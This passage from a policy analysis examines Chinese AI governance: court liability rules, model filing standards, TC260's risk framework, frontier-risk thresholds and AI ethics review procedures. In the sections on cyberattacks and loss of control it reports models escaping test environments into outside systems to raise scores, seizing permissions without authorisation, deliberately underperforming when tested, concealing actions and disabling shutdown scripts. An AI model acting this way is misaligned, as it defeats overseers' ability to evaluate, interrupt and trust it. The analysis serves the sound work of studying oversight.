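Through these routes, companies have to meet only the requirements that buyers set. A hospital that fears bad medical advice may insist on accuracy tests, but few customers have a reason to pay for tests of dangers that would mostly affect other people.

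### The courts

A court could rely on a standard when it decides whether a company took enough care. The main guide for Chinese judges in such cases is the Supreme People's Court's *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), a 24-article opinion issued on 7 September that applies existing law to AI disputes.

A company is liable under Article 3 only if it was at fault, unless a law provides for stricter liability. Judges are to consider how people use the system, how autonomous and transparent it is, and how far any harm could spread. They are also to consider what developers and providers did to prevent harm and what was technically possible.

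Standards could be relevant to this last factor, because a provider could present its test results, data checks and monitoring records under GB/T 45654 as evidence of the measures it took. But Article 3 does not mention technical standards, and neither does Article 7, which deals with providers of generative AI. Neither article makes compliance with a standard a defence or non-compliance proof of fault.

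Chinese commentary on the opinion does not fill this gap. Sun Haoliang (2026), a vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, explains in *规则转译* that medical and financial uses raise a provider's duty of care without changing the fault rule, but does not connect that duty with standards. In *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”*, Fang Jianzhong (2026), a professor at Hangzhou Dianzi University, writes that the criteria for finding fault still need to become more workable.

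The opinion comes closest to addressing standards where it discusses open-source software. According to People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026), judges weigh "safety compliance measures" and how much the parties disclosed. Compliance with a recommended standard could well count as such a measure, although the newspaper does not say so. Anyone who offers free, open-source code modules and has publicly explained their functions and safety risks may escape liability altogether.

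An earlier case shows how a court might reason. In June 2025 a chatbot gave the wrong campus address to a user who had asked about university admissions. According to Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG, the chatbot then insisted it was right and "promised" to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The user sued, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim. Liang dates the ruling to January 2026, while CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) dates it to December 2025.

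According to CTILS, the court found that the provider had taken reasonable care because it had used technical measures common in the industry to make answers more accurate and had warned users about mistakes. A later court could easily use a national standard that leading companies helped to draft as evidence of which measures are common. For now, the case supports using industry practice as evidence of care, and supports using standards only indirectly.

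Compliance would not protect a provider in every case, because a company with excellent test results could still lose a lawsuit if it ignored a complaint. Under Article 7, a provider is liable if its model produces content that violates someone's reputation, privacy or similar rights, the victim gives proper notice, and the provider does not act in time. Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, explained in 央视新闻's *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？* (2026) that courts cannot require providers to check and block every output in advance, because providers cannot predict what every user will type, but they can act once a victim tells them.

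Test results might even count against a company. People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”* (2026) reports that the court's adjudication committee does not rule out holding a provider liable, even if it received no notice, where it knew or should have known of a violation and did nothing. If a company's own tests revealed the fault, a claimant could use them to argue that it knew.

The courts may have their greatest effect on record-keeping. In copyright cases, a developer that denies infringement must produce evidence about its training data, its training process and how the model runs, according to China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026). Sun adds that if a party withholds electronic data without good reason, judges may presume the other side's claim is true. In such a case, a developer would need the licences, contracts and collection records that GB/T 45654 calls for.

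These rules put little pressure on companies to prevent a catastrophe, because most of them depend on an identifiable victim who complains or sues after the harm has begun.

### How strict is the gate?

CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the introduction to its translation of the final standard, questions whether competing companies will follow the stricter measures. This doubt is strongest for the measures that apply after launch. The standard requires a new assessment after each important update, but the provider organises that assessment itself, and the standard does not define "important". A company racing a rival to release a new version therefore has an incentive to call the update minor. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether a company refreshes its keyword list every week and its test bank every month.

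Supporters of the system can reply that filing does constrain companies, because it comes before launch, when a delay costs the company money and the regulator has the most leverage. The company has to produce evidence, and under the 2024 rules senior people had to sign a self-assessment. The regulator can run the same kinds of test itself instead of relying on the company's word. Few purely voluntary codes are backed by anything comparable.

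Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped write the final standard, together with universities and state bodies. The companies are unlikely to have agreed to tests they could not pass, which makes wide compliance more plausible. But the pass rates may then reflect what their models could already do, in which case the standard would bind companies without changing much.

To judge how strict the CAC's review is, it would be more useful to know how many applications it refused or sent back for more work, and how many services it removed after filing, than how many services are on file. The last figure includes only services that passed. A high rate of eventual success would not prove that the review was easy, since companies may have improved their models to pass.

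Judging by the texts, filing probably binds companies quite firmly when they enter the market and more loosely afterwards. It binds them most firmly on what a regulator can easily check, such as a signed report or a chatbot's answers to political questions. It binds them less on what only the company can see, such as how it filtered billions of items of training data.

### What filing misses

The standard defines a generative AI service as one that provides content "to the public", whether through a chat window or a programming interface. This definition excludes models that a company uses only for its own work, however capable they are. A developer could have such a model write software or run experiments for months without filing it, and could lose control of the model or have it stolen in that time.

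Open weights are the other large gap. A developer that publishes a model's weights without running a public service is not providing a service as the standard defines it. If another company builds a chatbot for the Chinese public on those weights, that company has to file the chatbot. But nobody files when a user downloads the weights and runs them privately, or when a foreign company uses them abroad. The 2024 definition covered only services to the public within China. The 2025 definition drops that limit, but a voluntary standard cannot extend a filing duty that comes from the interim measures.

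The new rules for models on phones and other devices do not close this gap, because they are written for services that a provider activates through an official channel and keeps updated. A person who downloads the weights and removes the safety training has no such provider. Chatbot companies also no longer have to build on a filed model, so a developer that only publishes weights has less reason than in 2024 to submit to any of these tests.

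## Do the standards cover frontier risks?

Chinese officials have described frontier risks in some detail since 2024, but mostly in guidance. The documents that specify how a company should test a model and what score it needs still deal mainly with content. Officials have moved furthest from warnings towards rules in the case of AI agents.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 publishes the fullest official account of AI risk in China, a framework it rewrites every September. Version 1.0 came out on 9 September 2024, version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Each version is published in Chinese and English, but TC260 releases it during China's annual cybersecurity week. Sheehan and Singer see the choice of a domestic event as one sign that the main readers are Chinese agencies, standards bodies and developers.

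Several bodies close to the CAC drafted the three versions. China's computer emergency response centre organised the work on version 2.0, according to an official announcement that Geopolitechs translated. For version 3.0, TC260 enlisted the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre, Xinhua reports. All three versions are guidance rather than law.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) closes with a table that pairs each risk with countermeasures. Some are technical steps for developers, service providers and users, and others are wider measures for agencies and industry. The table makes the framework fairly easy to criticise, because a reader can look up a risk and see how little TC260 proposes to do about it.

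Version 1.0 divided risks into two groups, those inherent in the technology, such as faulty data, and those that arise from its use. Version 2.0 added a third for wider effects on society, such as job losses and energy use. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the other main changes were a method for grading risks and new safety guidelines for each stage of an AI system's life. Version 3.0 keeps the three groups and gives AI agents and robots sections of their own.

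### Weapons and cyberattacks

In version 1.0, TC260 had already warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. In version 2.0, it addressed the knowledge behind these weapons. Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that AI training inevitably takes in knowledge with both peaceful and military uses. TC260 also warned that terrorists might obtain such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers. In September 2026 China's AI regulator flagged risks from AI in biology, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026).

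The main countermeasure in versions 1.0 and 2.0 is to keep sensitive data about these weapons out of training. Version 1.0 also calls for removing features that people might abuse and for better tracing of how customers use a system.

Filtering the training data is a sensible first step because a model is less likely to explain material it wasn't trained on. But the model can still get the missing knowledge later through retrieval, and a developer can't tell whether the filter worked without testing the finished model on weapons-related tasks. Version 1.0 calls for regular safety tests and detailed reports, but it does not specify a weapons test or a result that should stop a release.

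Cyberattacks get much more space in version 3.0. TC260 worried about attackers with little skill from the start. It now also describes defences that may fail because they rely on fixed rules and samples of known attacks, and agents that attack without being told to. In its scenario, an agent with a legitimate task crosses a boundary, forms the intention to attack and carries the attack out, in the worst case causing widespread damage without warning.

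TC260 cites industry reports of models that broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. That description fits a July 2026 intrusion reported by The Straits Times, in which escaped OpenAI agents got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A rule aimed only at malicious users would not have covered this case, because nobody misused the agents.

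### Loss of control

In version 1.0, loss of control was the last item under "ethical risks", after discrimination and changes to the social order. TC260 wrote that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. It listed two weak countermeasures: filtering data and checking outputs for discrimination, and equipping AI in government, critical infrastructure and similar sectors with emergency controls. Those controls would not cover an experimental model in a developer's laboratory.

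TC260 treated the subject more seriously in Version 2.0, making the prevention of loss of control a governing principle of the framework and adding the possibility of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence. In an appendix on trustworthy AI, it called for human control at critical stages, and it added circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations to the countermeasures. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes, according to Sheehan and Singer.

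In version 3.0, TC260 cites behaviour that developers and testers have reported. Some models take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation. Others detect that they are being tested and deliberately perform worse, or conceal what they have done. In the preface, TC260 also raises recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, and asks whether humans could become unable to predict and control the speed and direction of progress. It had already mentioned self-improving algorithms in a 2019 white paper, when the idea was far more speculative.

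The newer observations cast doubt on the older countermeasures. A one-click control helps only if the model does not interfere with it, and TC260 cites models that disabled a shutdown script. A safety test is of little use if the model hides its abilities. TC260 writes that such behaviour challenges both the ability to interrupt AI systems and the validity of safety evaluations. A good standard would therefore require testing the one-click control on a model that has both a reason and the means to avoid shutdown, and checking test results for deliberate underperformance.

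Xi Jinping has also raised the concern. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes his July 2026 call for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under control. Version 3.0 includes almost the same list in its principles. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes China's existing emergency management system as a foundation for this work but gives priority to prevention. It compares the measures it favors to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

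TC260 does not yet offer detailed requirements for managing catastrophic AI risks. Version 3.0 refers to "actively" studying shared norms for these risks, which suggests that the norms will not be ready soon.

### Open models

Sheehan and Singer describe version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. TC260 worried that flaws in an open model can spread to every product other companies build on it, and that criminals can more easily train "malicious models" of their own. It proposed assessing more thoroughly how flaws spread. Sheehan and Singer find this countermeasure unsatisfying. It also addresses only the first worry, because a criminal who retrains a model to write malware is misusing it deliberately, not inheriting a flaw.

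Version 3.0 goes further and lists prohibited acts in downloading and using open-source models, according to the interview carried by 华侨网. Companies and their lawyers can follow such a list, but it is unlikely to deter the criminals TC260 has in mind, who are already breaking binding laws.

A test before release would do more. The developer could remove a model's safety training, as a malicious user might, and then measure how much the model helps with an attack or a weapon. GB/T 45654 does not include such a test. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards include a role for outside evaluators and security researchers in testing open models, but the weights may already be public by then.

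### Five levels of risk

Since version 2.0, the framework has graded risk by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use. SESEC lists the five levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Higher levels are meant to bring stronger safeguards. TC260 wants each sector's regulators to adapt the scheme to their field, so that a health regulator, for example, could decide what counts as a major risk in a hospital.

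Ten days after the committee released version 2.0 of the scheme, it invited organisations to help draft a national standard based on it. SESEC calls the standard *Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application*.

How well the standard covers frontier risk depends largely on how it combines the three factors. Suppose it scored each from 1 to 5. A very capable model that only ten researchers use might score 5 for intelligence, 2 for scenario and 1 for scale. Averaging the scores would give about 2.7, between moderate and considerable. Using the highest score would rate the same model's risk as extremely serious. Using the highest score suits frontier risk better, because one copy of a dangerous model can be enough to cause a disaster.

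The title's reference to AI applications is also a concern, because a model can be dangerous before it has any application, for instance while its developer is still testing it.

Version 1.0 was more promising. In it, TC260 proposed registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities passed a certain threshold, and requiring safety protection throughout their life, from design and testing to maintenance. Such a rule would cover a frontier model regardless of its use, much like the "critical AI" category in Zhang Linghan's draft law. But TC260 didn't specify the threshold, so nobody can tell which models the rule would cover.

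### Rules for AI agents

Wen Yuheng explains in the 华侨网 interview why TC260 now treats agents separately: what they do in virtual space can spill over into the physical world. Version 3.0 sorts their risks into four groups:

- misuse of identities and permissions, such as an agent with more access than its task needs;
- errors in reasoning and planning, including an attacker's replacement of the agent's goal;
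- tampering with the tools an agent calls; and
- false, stolen or corrupted memories.

A nine-page appendix covers managing agent risk. Cybersecurity engineers would recognize most of the four groups, which helps because they already know how to limit permissions and keep logs.

The joint guidelines of May 2026 predate this appendix. According to The Straits Times, they identify data poisoning (tampering with the data an AI system learns from or uses), algorithm manipulation, system vulnerabilities and "operational loss of control" as security risks. "Operational loss of control" probably covers ordinary failures, such as an agent that deletes the wrong files, as well as the extreme scenarios in the framework. Even so, a developer that learns to notice, stop and undo small failures will be better prepared for large ones.

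The guidelines only require developers to get better at controlling agents, and almost any company can show that it is improving. A testable requirement would specify how quickly an agent must stop after a command, or what share of forbidden actions a monitoring system must catch.

Other documents on agents cover narrower matters, such as how agents connect to one another or, in a July 2026 industry pact, how they handle personal information. In January 2026, TC260 also issued a draft practice guide on the safe use of AI applications. Its drafters include banks and public bodies for health, education, transport and broadcasting, as well as Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Xiaomi. This group is better suited to deciding how a bank should use AI than when a frontier model is too dangerous to build. TC260's planned standards on agent safety may fill part of the gap.

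### What the official tests measure

The benchmark announced in July 2026 comes from the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which works under MIIT. According to Chen, it will evaluate generative AI on six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. It will cover 31 risks in five categories. The centre was still recruiting companies and experts to help build it.

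GB/T 45654 also has 31 risks in five categories, so the new benchmark probably uses the same list, especially as the centre wants it to support compliance. If it does, it will measure those risks more consistently but won't add weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

One part of the plan is relevant to frontier risk. The centre intends to test resistance to "jailbreaks", which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon may use the same tricks as someone who wants banned political content, so a model that resists them is safer in both respects. But a jailbreak test measures only how hard it is to get past the model's refusals. It does not measure how dangerous the model would be without them, which matters more for models with open weights.

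An earlier CAICT benchmark had more ambitious categories. ChinAI notes that it included "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", which both sound close to loss of control. However, CAICT's May 2025 update reported results only for hallucination, where all fifteen models had error rates above 10%.

Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, told CCTV News in September 2026 that China still lacked regular professional tests for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. In the same news report, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described the intended system, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. This design is reasonable and could include tests for frontier risks as easily as tests for content. But if regular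 tests of guardrails are still missing, regulators are unlikely to be routinely testing whether a model can deceive its evaluators.

### Yellow lines and red lines

China's closest thing to a working safety standard for frontier models is an unofficial document, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, published it in July 2025. The framework covers misuse, loss of control, accidents and harm to society as a whole.

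The framework uses two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning sign, and a red line marks a risk that nobody should accept. Together they create three zones, each with its own response:

1. A model in the green zone can go into normal use, with continued monitoring.
2. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards, and the developer should restrict its release.
3. A model that crosses a red line should not go any further: the developer suspends its development, its deployment or both.

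Evaluators classify a model by considering together the environment in which people will use it, the possible source of the threat, and the capabilities that would make the harm possible. A model with strong hacking skills may be tolerable in a closed laboratory with a few trusted users, but not once anyone can download it. This approach suits open-weight models better than a test of a chatbot's answers alone.

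The laboratory's first test report, also from July 2025, covered seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion. The evaluators could not rule out that most models were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

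The laboratory updated its tests in February 2026. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports on five areas: cyberattacks, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. The cyberattack scenarios are more complex than before, which matters because a model can find a flaw in a short exercise and still fail at an attack with many steps. But the tests no longer cover biological and chemical risks, although the first report had left the question of those risks open.

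Concordia AI also runs a platform that monitors frontier risks, and launched its second version in July 2026. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold, so the reassuring results from 2025 are a poor guide to newer models.

Companies do not have to use the Shanghai framework, so a developer can ignore its red lines. Shanghai AI Laboratory also builds models, so it is not a wholly independent judge of where those lines should be. But the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, so TC260 could easily draw on the framework if it decides to draft official thresholds.

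### Which risks have tests and thresholds

The table shows which documents name each frontier risk, test for it, set a threshold and require a response. "TC260" refers to the AI Safety Governance Framework, and "Shanghai" refers to the framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI.

| Frontier risk | Named | Test | Threshold | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical misuse | TC260, from 1.0; Shanghai | Shanghai (2025 only) | Shanghai | None |
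| Cyberattack | TC260, from 1.0; Shanghai | Shanghai (2025 and 2026) | Shanghai | None |
| Loss of control | TC260, from 1.0; agent guidelines; Shanghai | Shanghai (2025 and 2026) | Shanghai | Agent guidelines, in general terms |
| AI-driven AI research | TC260, in 3.0; Shanghai | Shanghai (2025 and 2026) | Shanghai | None |

The last column leaves out the Shanghai framework because its responses are voluntary. The threshold column leaves out TC260's five levels because they grade risk in general and set no limit for any of these four dangers. The whole table leaves out GB/T 45654, which has no test for any of the four, and the July 2026 benchmark, for which the centre has announced no such test.

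### Does naming a risk lead to regulating it?

Optimists can reply that the table shows an early stage of a normal process, because Chinese officials often describe a problem in guidance before standards and rules follow. Sheehan and Singer compare the AI Safety Governance Framework with the voluntary risk framework from NIST, the American standards agency, and expect China to turn its version into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster.

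The labelling of AI-generated content suggests that proposals in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework can become standards. Version 1.0, published in September 2024, called for rules on visible and hidden labels. Four months later, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out the framework, and by October 2025 some of the labelling standards were in force. The plan may also lead to standards on frontier risks, since Concordia AI found in early 2025 that Chinese technical standards plans included such risks.

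But labels were an easy case because the CAC already regulated online content, a label does not stop a company from releasing a model, and an inspector can see whether it is there. Frontier risks have none of these advantages. Testing for biological misuse requires specialists and careful handling of dangerous information, and a bad result could delay a leading company's most valuable product.

The record on weapons is discouraging because the requirements became weaker as the warnings became more detailed. When TC260's 2024 document on generative AI became a national standard, it lost its instruction on long-term dangers and weapons. The standard took effect two months after TC260 had described the danger from weapons more fully in version 2.0. Self-improving AI appeared in a white paper in 2019 and a preface in 2026, but there is still no official test for it.

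The sceptics are therefore right about what companies must do today, but their case is weaker if they conclude that officials care only about content. Within about a year of agents emerging as a concern, they were the subject of joint guidelines and a long appendix, and much of that material has nothing to do with political speech. The difficulty of measurement does not fully excuse the delay either. Chatbot providers built banks of thousands of test questions because regulators asked for them, and a similar demand would give developers a reason to build tests for cyberattacks or deception.

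The grading standard will be an early sign of TC260's direction. If its drafters measure "level of intelligence" by a model's performance in tests of dangerous abilities, regulators will have an official threshold they can attach duties to. If they measure it by how much of a task a product automates, a customer-service bot could receive a higher grade than an unreleased model that can break into a power grid.

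## Can ethics review stop a dangerous project?

Ethics review is the only one of China's softer tools that lets a committee reject an AI project before it starts. The committee can also send the developer's plan back for changes or halt the work later. Measures that ten agencies adopted in March 2026 require developers to submit risky AI projects for review. But the committee usually belongs to the developer, and the measures set no penalties of their own.

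### From principles to procedure

The ethics documents began as advice. In September 2021 a government expert committee on AI governance released ethical norms, which the science ministry published in *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021). The norms have six basic requirements, such as protecting privacy and keeping AI controllable, and 18 specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. The norms had no review procedure to back them.

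In March 2022 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics. The Opinions made "ethics first" a principle for all Chinese science and directed organisations in AI, medicine and the life sciences to set up ethics committees if their research involved sensitive areas.

In 2023, ten bodies, including the science and technology commission of the Central Military Commission, issued general measures setting out an ethics review procedure for every field of science, according to the science ministry's *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (2023). 周维佳, 孙悦 and 周吉银 (2024), in *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考*, write that the measures introduced an official list of risky activities and expert re-examination of the projects on it. Local governments then wrote their own guides. Chongqing's *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引*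 (2024) treats AI as a separate category of work and covers its management, development, supply and use, the same four activities as the 2021 norms.

MIIT and other agencies published draft ethics review measures for AI in August 2025. The final measures are dated 20 March 2026 and took effect that day, but were not made public until early April. In *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), MIIT explains that they adapt the scope, application documents and review criteria of the 2023 measures to AI. The 2023 measures still apply to anything the new ones don't cover. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026), 段志超 and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun describe the new measures as a procedural threshold that turns abstract principles into something companies can carry out and others can check.

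The agencies tightened the draft in two places. Under the draft, translated by CSET as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), only organisations "with the necessary prerequisites" would have had to set up a committee. The final text drops this condition and refers back to the 2023 duty, which covers AI organisations whose research involves ethically sensitive areas. It also bars a service centre from both reviewing and re-examining the same project.

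A third change weakened the measures. The draft required applicants to assess risks from the "intended use, misuse, and abuse" of their technology, but the final text refers only to risks from its expected applications. Getting a model to help with a biological weapon is misuse, so the draft would have made developers consider that danger whenever they applied for review. Under the final text, a careful committee can still ask about it.

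### Duties without penalties

The official Chinese text of the measures, reprinted in a bulletin of the Institute of Physics, CAS, uses mandatory language, requiring organisations to set up committees, project leads to apply for review, and committees to follow up on what they approve. State media call the measures a "guideline" in English, as in Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), which makes them sound optional.

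But the measures set no fine or other sanction for breaching these duties. Under Article 32, authorities handle violations under existing laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* also finds no standalone penalties. The measures probably lack them because the ministries issued the document as a numbered notice rather than a departmental rule. China's Administrative Penalty Law does not let such notices create penalties.

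A developer that skips review faces punishment only if another law covers what it did. If it misused personal data in training, the Personal Information Protection Law would apply. If it trained a dangerous agent without harming anyone, the closest fit is probably the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, which forbids research that violates technology ethics. Under that law, authorities can order the offender to correct the violation, confiscate illegal gains and, in serious cases, bar the offender from publicly funded research for a time. Such a ban would have little effect on a private company funded by investors.

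The *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023; AGORA's English version) at least define the violations: forging an approval, starting work without one, going beyond what the committee approved and obstructing a review. An organisation has the main responsibility for investigating violations by its own staff. If the organisation itself is suspected, a higher authority or the provincial science department investigates.

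### How a review works

The 2026 measures and the parts of the 2023 measures that still apply set out these steps:

1. **Application.** The project lead applies to the organisation's ethics committee. If the organisation has no committee, or its committee is not up to the task, the lead applies to a service centre. People without an employer also use a service centre.
2. **Documents.** The lead submits a project plan, a risk assessment with prevention and emergency plans, and a pledge to follow ethical rules. The plan covers funding, staff, algorithms, data sources, test methods, expected products and intended users.
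3. **Choice of procedure.** The committee decides whether to accept the application and whether to use the general, simplified or emergency procedure. Two members can handle a simplified review, which is for projects no riskier than everyday life, minor changes and routine follow-up. Emergency reviews should generally take no more than 72 hours.
4. **Meeting.** In the general procedure, at least five members meet. They must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. Outside advisers may attend but cannot vote.
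5. **Decision.** Within 30 days, or longer in complex cases, the committee approves the project, asks for a revised application or rejects it. Approval takes two-thirds of the members present, so two members out of five can block a project. The applicant has three working days to appeal.
6. **Re-examination.** If the project is on the official list, a panel of outside experts reviews the committee's preliminary approval within another 30 days. The committee then makes its final decision on the basis of the panel's opinion.
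7. **Follow-up.** The committee generally checks an approved project again within 12 months, or within six if the project is on the list. It can suspend or end the work.

The 2023 measures also let a committee approve a project on condition that the applicant made changes. The 2026 measures leave out this option, so an AI project that needs changes has to come back for another decision.

The committee judges each project on six criteria:

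- **Human well-being:** whether the project has scientific and social value, and benefits that justify its risks.
- **Fairness:** whether the choice of training data and the design of the system are reasonable and guard against discrimination.
- **Controllability:** whether the system can cope with extreme situations and interference, whether users can control it and intervene, and whether there are plans for monitoring and emergencies.
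- **Transparency:** whether the developer discloses how the system works and what risks it poses.
- **Accountability:** whether logs make each stage traceable and the staff have suitable qualifications.
- **Privacy:** whether the developer protects personal data.

Controllability is the criterion closest to frontier risk. *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究*, a 2025 study by the MIIT think tank CCID, counts loss of control among five kinds of AI ethics risk, which supports reading the criterion broadly. None of the criteria mentions weapons or cyberattacks, although a committee could consider both when it weighs risks against benefits. The measures also give no test or pass mark for any of the six criteria, so two committees could reach opposite decisions on the same plan.

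### Example: an autonomous research agent

Suppose a frontier developer wants to train an agent that does AI research. The agent will write code, run experiments on the company's computers and look for better ways to train the next model. Only the company's researchers will use the agent.

A dangerous project may never reach the ethics committee. Staff first assess the ethical risk themselves, using a method the committee wrote. The project needs review only if it may raise ethical risks in areas such as human dignity, public order, health or the environment. A project lead could honestly decide that an internal research tool raises no such risks, and no outsider would see that decision.

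If the project lead does apply for review, the committee will probably approve the project. The company can show that it logs the agent's actions, that researchers can stop the agent and that someone monitors it. These precautions are sensible, but the committee does not have to find out whether the agent would try to evade them.

The committee also decides whether the project is on the re-examination list. The closest match on the list is the entry for highly autonomous decision-making systems used in settings with risks to safety or personal health. A software office is not obviously such a setting. But the entry uses the word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, so a cautious committee could apply it to an agent with access to important computer networks.

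The result would depend on the details of the project, as the table shows.

| Change to the project | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has no logs or stop control | The committee asks for a revised plan | It fails on accountability and controllability |
| The agent also runs a chemistry laboratory | Outside experts re-examine it | It acts with high autonomy where people could get hurt |
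| Halfway through training, the agent becomes able to break into computer systems | The committee misses it unless the project lead reports it | The next follow-up may be almost a year away |
| The company turns the agent into a public chatbot | Outside experts re-examine it, or the authorities waive this step | A system that can sway public opinion is on the list, but Article 26 may apply |
| The company publishes the agent's weights | The company probably needs a new approval | The original plan covered internal use only |

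The science ministry has since published guidance that would suit this agent better, but it is for robots. The ministry released these ethics guidelines for research on intelligent robots on 30 November 2026, according to 央视新闻's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (2026). Developers of highly autonomous robots that keep learning should monitor how this learning affects human supervision, and define which decisions the robot may make alone and when a person must confirm an action. A software agent that rewrites training code needs the same limits, and the ministry could extend them to agents with few changes.

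### What review adds to filing

Ethics review can cover models that filing does not, including those a company uses only internally or releases only as open weights. The ethics measures apply to research and development in China, regardless of who will use the result. A committee could therefore examine an open-weight model before anyone downloads it.

The other advantage of ethics review is that it can stop a project at the planning stage, when a refusal costs the company much less. Once a company has paid for a large training run, it has a strong reason to release the model, and its managers will press reviewers to agree. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* compares this kind of oversight, with approval first and monitoring afterwards, to the regulation of medicines and medical research.

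However, reviewers at an early stage have only a plan to judge, and they can tell little from it about what a frontier model will be able to do. A drug trial starts with a known molecule and results from animals, but developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it. The follow-up is therefore at least as important as the first approval.

The measures require the project lead to report changes in risk promptly, but don't define what counts as a change. Committees could solve this by making their approvals depend on test results. For example, a committee could allow training to continue only while the model stays below the yellow lines in the Shanghai framework, and require a new review if the model crosses one. The committee can already suspend the project at that point, so this would not need a new law.

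### The developer's own committee

There are good reasons to put the committee inside the company, where its members can see trade secrets, talk to the engineers and learn about a project early. Few outsiders know enough about frontier training to ask the right questions. The 2023 measures also require at least seven members, some from other organisations, and rules on conflicts of interest.

These safeguards are weaker than they look. The company appoints the committee's members, can renew their terms and pays for the committee. The 2023 measures do not specify how many members must come from outside the company. They required a quorum to include each category of member, including outsiders, but the 2026 quorum rule refers instead to a list of professional backgrounds. Read literally, the 2026 rule lets five company employees approve a project.

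Committee members may also lack the necessary skills. Liu Junrong, a medical ethicist at Guangzhou Medical University, told 张帆 (2026, *AI与伦理*) that Chinese ethics committees vary widely in their ability to review research. Liu wants committees without the right experts to hire independent advisers, and warns researchers against complying only in form. Medicine has had ethics committees for decades, so the new AI committees are unlikely to do better at first.

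A service centre is more independent of the developer, but the developer commissions its reviews, and the centre may not want to lose a client. The local or central authorities that supervise it may also want to attract AI companies. Organisations working on a joint project can recognise one another's reviews, which saves time but could let the most lenient committee decide for all of them.

Expert re-examination is the strongest check on the developer because members of the original committee cannot take part. The panel needs at least five respected specialists, as well as experts in fields such as ethics and law, and two-thirds of all its members must agree. It relies mainly on the developer's documents and the original committee's opinion. It can question the staff, but the measures do not provide for it to test the model. When judging whether the committee's opinion was reasonable, the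 panel must also consider the state of China's scientific and technological development, so a developer could argue that caution would hold the country back.

### What the list leaves out

Three kinds of AI project need expert re-examination:

- systems that join humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications that can mobilise the public or guide its opinions; and
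- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

The list does not mention models that can help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or improve AI systems. A project involving such a model needs a second review only if it also fits one of the three descriptions.

The ethics list has not kept up with the warnings in TC260's framework. Its three entries come almost unchanged from the 2023 list, which had seven entries for all of science. The other four cover biology and medicine, including the creation of new species and research that alters the genes of human embryos. They apply to scientists who do such work, but not to a developer whose model could teach someone else to do it.

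This is the easiest weakness to fix. MIIT and the science ministry, together with other departments, can change the list at any time without rewriting the measures. They could add models that cross a threshold in tests of biological, cyber or AI research ability. To apply such an entry, committees would need agreed tests and a rule requiring developers to repeat them during training.

### The Article 26 waiver

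Even a project on the list may avoid re-examination. Article 26 lets the authorities waive it for activities that companies must already register, file or seek approval for, if that procedure includes ethical requirements. Its examples are deep synthesis (AI-generated media), recommendation algorithms and generative AI services. MIIT says the waiver is meant to reduce the burden on companies.

The agencies widened the waiver in 2026. The 2023 version referred to "administrative examination and approval" and similar measures, and included an instruction for the approving departments to take their ethics duties seriously. The 2026 version also names registration and filing, and omits the instruction.

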